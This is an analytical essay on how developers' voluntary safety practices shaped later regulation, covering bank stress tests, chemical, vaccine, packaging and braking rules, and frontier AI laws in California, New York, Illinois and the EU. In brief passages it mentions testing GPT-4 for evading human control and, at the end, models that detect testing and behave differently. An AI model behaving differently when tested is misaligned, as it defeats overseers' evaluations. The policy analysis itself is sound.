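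The two sides also disagree about the extra capital that banks hold above their requirement because the test is unpredictable. Banks see this capital as a cost of uncertainty, since they could otherwise lend the money or pay it to shareholders. Barr counts it as protection against a crisis, and he expected it to shrink as the test became more routine. Both views can be right, and choosing between them means deciding how much lending or profit to give up for greater safety.

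In 1993, banks argued that a rigid standard method would discourage them from developing better risk models, and they persuaded the Basel Committee. Barr thought publishing the Federal Reserve's models would have a similar effect, because banks would manage their business to suit those models and neglect their own. If many banks then bought assets whose risks the models understated, the whole system would become more exposed to the same mistake.

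Barr feared that inviting comments every year would stop the Federal Reserve from updating its models quickly. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new ones. Barr voted against this, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) he called it an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze did not clearly help the banks, because new buffers might well have been lower on average than the frozen ones. In the 2026 test, banks' capital fell by less than in any year since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

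Another option was to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Barr preferred this, as American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* reports. So did Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and use the results to challenge banks. This change would also weaken the legal case for public comment, because the test would no longer determine a binding requirement. But banks might find it easier to ignore a test with no direct consequences. The 2009 test was effective partly because banks that did badly had to find more capital.

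### Influence over procedure and influence over method

Banks influenced how regulators measured risk in 1996, and in 2026 they gained influence over how the Federal Reserve makes its decisions. They can now see the models and scenarios in advance and comment on them, but the Federal Reserve still writes the scenarios, runs the models and decides which comments to accept. Banks gained this influence through their trade groups and the threat of a lawsuit, not through any practice they had adopted early. A bank that had invested heavily in its own stress testing got the same right to comment as any other bank or member of the public.

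A right to comment can still give commenters influence over method, but the signs so far are mixed. *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the final scenarios for 2026 were substantially similar to the drafts. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) found that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, though the framework as a whole hardly changed.

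The models themselves are likely to matter more. Barr calculated that the proposed models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve said that changes to the model that projects banks' income and expenses before losses would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates, giving banks a reason to make optimistic ones. When the Federal Reserve adopted the final rules in September 2026, it also asked for comments on a revised model of non-interest income, meant to better reflect differences between banks' businesses.

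## AI developers' evaluation practices and the laws of 2025 and 2026

The Basel Committee could examine banks' risk models in 1994 because the banks already had them. Legislators who took up AI safety thirty years later were in a similar position, because a few frontier developers had already published documents listing the severe risks they tested for and had let outsiders test some of their models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted rules that contain much of what these companies were doing. The rules differ most on whether anyone outside the company must check its work.

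### What developers did before they had to

Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both set capability thresholds, such as a model giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and described the safeguards the company would apply if a model reached them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments to publish such frameworks and withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Outside testing began earlier. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let an independent research group check whether the model could acquire resources and evade human control.

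Regulation looked likely when developers wrote their frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that in 2023 OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models while the EU was rewriting its AI Act to cover them. The frameworks therefore fit the definition of anticipatory compliance, though some of the people who wrote them were also worried about the risks.

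Companies' practices were less impressive than their published frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, rated companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34 percent. Both groups want stricter rules and chose their own criteria, but the low scores are a reason not to treat a published framework as proof that a company follows it.

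### Practice and law compared

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but its requirements for frameworks and audits begin only in 2028.

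The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead leaves the details of developers' duties to a Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the developers that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

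METR, a research group that also tests models for developers, has summarised the rules clause by clause. The table compares those rules with what the early adopters were already doing.

| Feature | Early voluntary practice | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Several developers published one | Publish one and follow it | The same, from 2028 | Write one, follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary if needed to manage the risk |
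| Risk assessment | Company chose its tests and thresholds | Company explains its tests and thresholds, and summarises results when it releases a model | The same | Company assesses a set list of risks and reports to the AI Office before release |
| Mitigation | Company chose its safeguards | Company describes its safeguards and follows its own plan | The same | Company must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable |
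| Incident reports | No common practice | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Third-party evaluation | Some outside tests, on terms the company agreed to | Company discloses whether and how it used outsiders | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | Outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions |

(CSIS gives 15 days for incident reports in Illinois, but METR cites the section of the act that sets 72 hours. All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

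The American laws follow company practice most closely in the first three rows. These laws require a developer to have a plan, publish it and follow it, with fines in California of up to $1 million per violation, but they don't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests it must pass. Like the process-safety rule for chemical plants, they prescribe a management system and let each company decide what goes in it. The EU Code goes further by requiring a company to defend its judgment to an official. But the public may see less in Europe, where companies need to publish only summaries, and only when that helps to manage the risk.

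The state laws also cover few companies. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used over 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By that list, the heavier duties would not have applied to Anthropic, although the company had told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself. The list may well be incomplete, because outsiders can only estimate the computing power used to train most models. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, and its AI Office can also designate models below it.

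### Two comparisons and their limits

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025. All nine had four measures in common: developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and reduce those risks.

This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because the nine documents represent far fewer than nine independent opinions. The six state bills are closely related, and the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two of them. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it. CSIS also chose Anthropic's proposal over the frameworks that OpenAI and Google use, because Anthropic had written it for legislators. Such a proposal is likely to resemble the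 bills whether or not it influenced them.

CSIS describes a 2025 study in which researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public frameworks with the safety measures in the EU Code and found a great deal of alignment. This is some evidence that the Code contained little that was unfamiliar to companies. But the researchers compared only texts, so they could not show whether companies followed their frameworks, and the low scores from the rating groups suggest that many did so poorly. The similarity also doesn't show who influenced whom, because experts began drafting the Code in 2024, while companies were still writing and revising their frameworks, and each side could read the other's work.

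### The clause on outside checks

Outside evaluators test a model, for instance to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, while outside auditors check whether a company has followed its rules. Developers had mostly invited evaluators, but the clause that American legislators argued over concerned auditors.

The outside audit requirement first appeared in SB 1047, the California bill that Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and let a state agency set binding requirements for the auditors. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the clause could produce "a well-functioning audit ecosystem", or else audits that missed the bill's core safety aspects. Newsom vetoed the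 bill that September, citing its focus on the largest models rather than its audits.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report called third-party risk assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand the technology's risks. SB 53 had no audit clause until July, when the California legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) persuaded Wiener to add one. The committee cited the report and compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. From 2030, the clause would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety protocols, and whether the protocols were clear enough to check. The committee allowed more than four years because there were few qualified auditors, and it hoped the requirement would create a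 market for them.

Encode (2025), a youth-led campaign group and co-sponsor of the bill, published a coalition's letter supporting the amended version in August. Industry groups objected to the audits. CTA (2025), which represents more than 1,200 consumer technology companies, told Newsom that the new clause showed the bill had "moved in the wrong direction". BSA (2025), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the audits premature. It argued that companies had no good way to choose an auditor, auditors had no common standards, and an audit could expose trade secrets and personal data.

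These were real difficulties in 2025, but the clause would not have applied until 2030. BSA's later position also makes its objection harder to accept. In August 2026 California was considering SB 813, which would have the state set requirements for independent AI auditors. BSA called that premature too, partly because the state had no general requirement for private companies to have audits. If legislators accepted both arguments, audit requirements and audit standards would each have to wait for the other.

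On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom asking him to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention audits. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to federal testing. Like Alcoa with its emissions cuts, it wanted credit for what it had already done. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* presents the request as a way to escape California's stricter rules.

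By early September legislators had removed the audit clause. In its second analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that this and several other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made companies' assessments of models they used internally confidential. The whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors, including outside testers, who reported a danger.

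It is harder to say which companies were responsible. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53. None of them testified at the final committee hearing. In the transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (CalMatters, 2025), one legislator asks why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replies that he can't speak for them. The public opposition came from trade associations. An Encode representative said at the hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Since Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, his staff may have had more influence than any company.

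Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, only after the clause was removed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to back the bill. The letter of support that the committee reprinted praised disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates" and did not mention audits. A company with a record of outside testing was therefore willing to support a law that left such testing optional, though this does not show that Anthropic wanted the clause removed.

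### New York, Europe and Illinois

New York's independent audit requirement disappeared too, though accounts conflict on when. CSIS says that it was in the first version of the RAISE Act, met fierce opposition, and was missing from the text the governor signed. In July 2025 the California committee wrote that the version New York's legislature had just passed required independent audits, and CTA objected to the same requirement in August. But the committee didn't repeat the statement when it compared the two bills again in September, and its July analysis may have relied on an older draft. CTA is the only opponent named in these accounts, so they give no evidence of how individual developers acted. The final act, like California's, requires companies only to disclose whether and how they use outsiders.

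European drafters kept an outside check in the form of a test of the model. METR explains that a company signing the Code should have independent evaluators assess each new frontier model, and reassess the most capable ones at least every six months. Evaluators should have adequate access and resources, with at least twenty business days recommended. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Companies will often be able to argue for the first exception, since many new models are modest updates. The second exception will matter less if the number of evaluators grows.

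According to CSIS, industry complained that the clause went beyond the AI Act, which lets companies evaluate their own models. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who led the drafting of the Code's measures on reducing risk, insisted that companies should not be left to evaluate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the other signatories accepted the reduced clause. Signing is weak evidence that they liked it, because a company that refuses has to find another way to satisfy the same regulator.

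Illinois reversed the American pattern in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary. METR stresses that the auditor checks whether the company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass easily, much as chemical makers could pass Responsible Care's early verification by having a transport plan, whether or not it worked.

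This time two leading developers supported mandatory audits. *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, and that Google, xAI and Meta had not immediately replied to questions. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic claimed to be the first AI lab to support the bill, and that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Amazon and Apple as partners, opposed it. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously.

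OpenAI's change of position was probably partly strategic. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Illinois modelled its bill on the California and New York laws, and that industry lobbyists were urging legislators to build a "de facto" national standard from matching state laws. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that wants the same rules everywhere may accept an extra clause to get them, especially if the clause mainly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. Concern about risk had also grown since the previous summer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and the White House then considered reviewing models before release, even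 though it opposed regulation.

Companies that already used outside testers did not clearly behave differently in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with the federal government's AI testing centre, yet OpenAI's trade group fought the audit requirement in California's bill, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only after the requirement was gone. In 2026 the supporters of mandatory audits were OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that had accepted federal testing first. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar testing agreements only that year. This pattern would fit the idea of raising rivals' costs, because a company used to outside scrutiny should find an audit less disruptive. But two companies are a very small sample, and both also had reasons unrelated to testing for wanting a national standard.

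### How much of this came from the companies?

CSIS attributes the similarity between the laws and company practice to "coevolution". It says the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in several drafting processes between 2023 and 2025, and that neither side simply copied the other. Bengio supported SB 1047 before working on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and co-wrote the California report. State legislators also coordinated with one another.

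This is a good explanation of why the laws resemble each other, but it does not rule out company influence, because experts who work on three documents can carry a company's idea into all three. It is more useful to ask which parts of the laws can be traced to a particular source.

Capability thresholds are the best evidence that companies' existing practice influenced legislation. SB 53's early text covered testing and safeguards but did not require companies to disclose thresholds. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted documents in which Google reported that a model had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to the company's "high risk" level for biology. The committee observed that thresholds were "ubiquitous" and said the bill should therefore require companies to disclose them, which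 the final law does.

SB 53 also lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a system card or model card, which companies were already publishing with new models. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. That description would have helped to reassure opponents, but Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what the company and other developers already did.

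Anthropic's transparency proposal had a more limited effect. In July 2025, nine days after Anthropic published it, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 and credited the proposal. Such a precise figure is good evidence of influence, but legislators raised it to $500 million less than two months later. SB 53 kept a revenue threshold, and New York and Illinois adopted one too, but the threshold was a suggestion about whom to regulate and did not come from any practice that Anthropic had tried.

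OpenAI may have got part of what it asked for. The July version of SB 53 did not let companies comply through other rules, but the September version allows a state agency to accept federal laws, regulations or guidance instead, provided they are at least as strict. This is much narrower than Lehane's request, because it leaves out the EU Code and doesn't let a company qualify just by signing an agreement with a federal agency. Others also wanted to avoid conflict with federal rules, so the link between this change and OpenAI's letter is only plausible.

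Other parts of the laws clearly have other origins. The 10^26-operation figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Incident reporting appears in most of the laws CSIS compared but was not a standard part of the voluntary documents. The California report recommended it after looking at how other industries report failures. Tran traces support for whistleblower protection to a scandal in May 2024, when OpenAI was criticized for pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, so in this case a company's conduct influenced the law by making people want to forbid it.

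SB 53's main features could have come from SB 1047 rather than directly from company documents, because the earlier bill already contained safety protocols, risk assessments, audits and whistleblower protections. But Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks, which may have influenced it. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's most demanding parts, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Early practice can't explain why the ban was dropped, because companies had promised in Seoul to withhold such models. The veto of SB 1047 and the industry's lobbying are better explanations.

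Without the companies' frameworks, legislators would probably still have required some kind of risk assessment, as the EU did in its AI Act, but they might have had to define the risk thresholds themselves or leave them to an agency. The companies influenced the laws most clearly by showing that a developer could set and publish its own thresholds, which let legislators regulate without deciding how much danger was too much.

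According to CSIS, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 uses the core measures of the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years. It also draws on recent laws in Virginia and Connecticut that provide for independent verification organisations.

### Laws that depend on documents companies can rewrite

One difficulty with making a framework binding is that the developer can change it, whereas a carmaker can't change the speed at which its brakes must pass a federal test. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but doesn't require a regulator's approval or set a minimum level for the safeguards.

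The two oldest frameworks have become more permissive in important respects. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, and turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry. The same revision also committed Anthropic to regular public reports on risk.

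Anthropic warned California's legislators that without SB 53, competition might tempt developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law is more likely to prevent cuts to disclosure than cuts to safety, because it requires developers to publish their frameworks but allows them to weaken those frameworks if they publish the changes and explain why. Illinois-style audits have the same limit, since the auditor checks a company against the framework it has at the time.

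Publicly revising a policy can still harm a company, because journalists, customers and employees can compare the old version with the new one. Transformer pointed out that published policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which is an example of legal endogeneity. These risks might discourage one company from falling behind the others. They would be less of a deterrent if all the leading developers lowered their standards together, because a court that looked to industry practice would then find a lower standard.

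The EU has more protection against this. A signatory to the Code must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties. The Code still leaves much of that judgment to the company, and its effect will depend on how often officials disagree with the company's conclusions.

The American laws don't require companies to keep their strongest voluntary promise, which is not to release models that pose too great a risk. An early version of RAISE would have prohibited such releases, but legislators removed that clause. CSIS notes that Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos was in keeping with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have compelled it.

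### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a much stronger law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. The essay also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

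David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had made a similar complaint in the summer, comparing the ideas of Anthropic's Dario Amodei to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) described that complaint in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* and replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is fair, but an industry can thrive under rules that favour some of its members.

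Sacks's suspicion is most plausible for the parts of the outline that Anthropic already practises. The company assesses its models' risks and has let outsiders test them for years, so a legal duty to do both would probably burden it less than a rival starting from scratch. The waiting period is harder to judge because it would slow the leading developers most but could also protect whichever of them was ahead when the rule took effect.

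A motive of this kind alone would not establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Sacks would also have to show that outside testing or a waiting period would leave the public worse off. The charge is least convincing for the power to block training, because no developer has voluntarily given a government that power, and officials could use it against Anthropic as readily as against its competitors.

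## What made early influence last, and what this predicts for AI evaluation

Frontier AI laws are too new to show which of developers' early practices will last. The older industries have been through decades of revisions, lawsuits and accidents, so their records are more useful. The table compares five cases, first by the four tests of lasting influence and then by the conditions in each industry.

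| | Chemical process safety (1992 rule) | Automatic braking (2016 pledge, 2024 rule) | Biologics licensing (1902 act) | Tamper-resistant packaging (1982 rule) | Bank risk models (1996 rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the practice come first? | Yes, though officials had similar ideas | Yes | Yes, at the largest firms | Yes, for a minority of packages | Yes |
| Does the rule resemble it? | Yes, in approach | Only in the technology | Partly | Partly | Yes in method, no in strictness |
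| Would the rule have been different otherwise? | Probably, in form | Probably not in content | Perhaps; large firms probably wanted the law | Probably not much | Yes; the regulators changed their draft |
| Did the resemblance survive? | Yes, still in force | There was little to survive | Yes, licensing continues | Yes, with stricter seals | Partly; models remain, under tighter limits |
| Could anyone measure results? | Emissions yes, rare disasters hardly | Yes, on a test track | Yes, purity and strength | Yes, by looking at the package | Daily losses yes, crisis losses rarely |
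| Did an outside body check them before the rule? | Rarely | Insurers' institute rated cars | Occasional state inspections | No | Supervisors ran a trial |
| Could the regulator measure for itself? | It could inspect plants but not measure the risk | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Not at first; much more after 2008 |
| Did an accident intervene? | Several, before the rule | No single one | Yes, just before the act | Yes, weeks before the rule | Yes, twelve years after the rule |
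| Did firms act together? | Yes | Yes | A few large firms did | Both together and alone | They built models alone and lobbied together |

Some of these entries are judgments, above all those about what a rule would have been without the early practice.

Process safety and bank risk models come closest to passing all four tests. In both, firms already had a working system for managing a danger that officials could not easily measure, and the rule let them keep running it. The braking pledge had the least influence on a rule's content, and there the regulator had its own track tests. Early practice may therefore last best where officials depend on firms for measurement. However, the five industries differ in many other ways, so they are evidence for or against a general claim, but not proof.

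### The form of a practice lasts longer than its pass mark

A voluntary practice has a form, such as writing a safety plan or fitting a certain kind of brake. It may also have a pass mark, a minimum for how well the plan or brake has to work. If the form lasts longer than the pass mark, we would expect later rules to keep the form but change the pass mark.

Cars fit this well. Automatic braking is becoming compulsory, but the rule left out the pledge's low speed thresholds. Banks fit too, since regulators accepted their models but set a far stricter multiplier than they wanted. Much later, regulators also replaced value-at-risk itself, so the form of a practice can eventually be replaced too. In medicines, the packaging rule and the international guideline on clinical trials have both kept their basic requirements while the details have changed. The chemical case is a weaker test because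 the industry's codes had almost no pass marks for regulators to drop.

The hypothesis holds in all four industries with one clear exception, NHTSA's standard for electronic stability control, which required no more than nearly all existing systems could already do. A pass mark can survive if nearly every firm meets it and the regulator sees no reason to require more.

### Outside verification comes late and against resistance

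American chemical makers began requiring third-party certification thirteen years after adopting Responsible Care. Carmakers vouched for their own results under the braking pledge. These two cases support the hypothesis, but others don't.

The largest vaccine makers welcomed federal inspection in 1902. Chemical distributors made outside audits compulsory years before chemical makers did. Banks accepted supervisors' approval of their models from the first day of the 1996 rule. Government inspectors and bank supervisors are outsiders who can fail a firm, though they are not strictly third parties. Drug companies had no outside check on their packaging before 1982 and, as far as the record shows, there was no dispute about one.

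The firms that accepted checks early got something in return. A vaccine maker got a federal licence it could show to nervous customers, a distributor kept its suppliers, and a bank usually got a lower capital requirement. Chemical makers got much less from verification until their customers began asking for it. These cases therefore support only a narrower version of the hypothesis, that outside verification comes late unless passing it gets a firm something it wants.

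### An accident shifts control to the state where the state can measure for itself

After the deaths of 1901, federal officials began testing batches of smallpox vaccine and issuing a standard antitoxin, both of which they could do in a laboratory. After the chemical disasters of the 1980s, OSHA could inspect plants but could not measure the chance of a rare explosion, and it left each company to analyse its own hazards.

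Banking fits the pattern, but in reverse order, because the crisis came first and gave the Federal Reserve a reason to build its own models. Thalidomide is harder to fit, because Congress gave the FDA the power to decide whether a drug could be sold as effective, but companies still ran the trials. The FDA only needed to be able to judge the evidence that companies produced under its rules.

An accident isn't necessary, since Congress ordered the braking rule without a single disaster to respond to. Federal control can also lapse, as it did over security at chemical sites. The remaining hypothesis is that an accident brings officials in, and their ability to judge results affects how much they leave to firms.

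### Firms that lose on content regain ground through deadlines, procedure and courts

Carmakers failed to get the braking tests softened, then sued, and NHTSA has now proposed giving them two more years to comply. Banks lost control of the stress test after 2008 and later used the threat of a lawsuit to win a say in its models and scenarios.

The other industries offer little support. Chemical companies asked for more time in 1992 and mostly didn't get it. Large vaccine makers and drug companies backed their rules, so they had less to win back, though drug companies did get a generous deadline for selling old stock.

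Carmakers and banks both faced a numerical test that was expensive to pass, which may be why they kept fighting it. A company that writes its own safety plan has less reason to sue over it. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for demanding numerical rules but not for rules in general. The carmakers and banks have also won only limited concessions so far. The proposed braking rule keeps the ban on contact, and the Federal Reserve still decides what goes into its models.

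### A single early adopter gains over rivals only if the rule costs them more

This is nearly true by definition, because a rule that costs every firm the same gives none of them an advantage. It still helps identify which early adopters had something to gain from a law.

DuPont had an advantage over its rivals because it was ahead in substitutes for CFCs. The large vaccine makers had one because they already employed bacteriologists, while several smaller producers closed rather than face inspection. Johnson & Johnson gained no such advantage from the packaging rule, which required less of its rivals than the company was already doing. Tylenol's recovery probably owed more to customers' trust than to the rule. J.P. Morgan gave its risk method away, and any bank with an approved model could use the 1996 rule. Carmakers acted together, so the pledge favoured none of them much. Toyota, which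 had adopted automatic braking early, petitioned against parts of the stricter rule.

AI researchers disagree about whether developers want this kind of advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. This fairly describes recent decades, but they include few cases in which a company had already paid for a safety practice that its rivals lacked.

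### The cases that are missing

All five cases ended in a rule, which is largely why anyone wrote about them. If an industry adopted a safety practice that faded without becoming law, there may be no hearings, lawsuits or histories that record it. This gap in the record makes early compliance look more influential than it is.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose firms in 100 industries each adopt some practice early. Laws follow in 40 of those industries, and 20 of the laws take their main features from the early practice. A researcher who studies only the industries with laws will find that early practice shaped half of the laws, even though only one in five of the early practices shaped a law.

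The error can also make the share too low. Suppose that in 12 of the 60 industries without a law, the early adopters' practice satisfied the public and no one pressed for legislation. Those early adopters had more influence than any others, and they are also missing from the count. Including them raises the share from 20 to 32 percent.

A fairer study would start from abandoned rules or early practices rather than finished rules. A researcher could, for example, take the many rules that federal agencies begin and then drop, and ask what firms were doing at the time. In AI, researchers can still list companies' practices before anyone knows which will become law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a start by comparing company policies with the new rules. Company policies and the EU Code both partly cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots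 and encouragement of self-harm, but the California and New York frontier laws so far leave them out. A study that began with those two laws would miss this early practice.

### How AI scholars use the history of other industries

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics who advised California's governor, relies heavily on historical cases. It discusses the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels at length, and pesticides, building codes and seat belts more briefly. It concludes from the internet's history that early choices are hard to undo. Researchers knew about the internet's security weaknesses well before 1988, when a student's program got into 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, and many of those weaknesses remained afterwards. The report concludes from the tobacco and oil cases that officials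 should use companies' expertise but verify what companies tell them.

These are good arguments for verification, but we can learn little from them about early adopters. The tobacco and oil companies hid what they knew, and Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues also chose moments when regulation might have changed the outcome, so their examples tend to be ones where the government acted too late. Seat belts are a more relevant example. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, despite the car industry's opposition.

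Cigarette companies successfully lobbied for a single mild warning sentence on each packet, and weak federal rules then overrode states' attempts to go further. This precedent matters more now than it did in 2025 because Congress is considering bills that would override state AI laws. If one passes, its content will matter more than anything the states have copied from developers.

Brundage and colleagues expect early norms about access, testing and disclosure to have a similar lasting influence, acting as "soft law" and limiting what later regulators can realistically demand. They also observe that outside oversight has usually followed disasters, with a partial exception in aviation. Industry leaders championed the American air safety law of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal standards, much as the vaccine makers had wanted federal licences.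 Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the paper gives prominent examples of audits that failed, including Enron's.

Scholars of regulatory capture are more worried about industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In 15 of 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, and some feared that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were already setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices made law,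 so that they would have little more to spend while competitors had to catch up.

Most of these experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and they worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that developers were trying to build legal barriers. One thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run can cost a billion dollars. The researchers conducted the interviews before any of the state laws on frontier AI had passed, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

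Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and call capture an emergency. They found 249 instances of 27 "mechanisms of capture" in 100 news articles. Their count includes lobbying and private meetings whether or not these changed a rule, and they say they did not measure how far capture occurs. The two people who labelled each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. More usefully for this question, they say that drafters diluted the EU Code at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. If so, companies' influence may show most clearly in what a rule leaves out, which comparing company documents with the final text would miss.

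Companies are unlikely to be overwhelming officials with technical citations in public comments on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. These findings don't rule out influence through private meetings, or through the frameworks and test results that companies publish themselves.

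### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

AI tests go out of date much faster than crash tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A deeper problem, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is that recent models can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently. The paper concludes that making companies disclose more will not solve this, though its ratings of oversight arrangements come from a single analyst. Both problems make a fixed pass mark hard to write into law, so the form of companies' practice should have an even greater advantage in AI than in cars.

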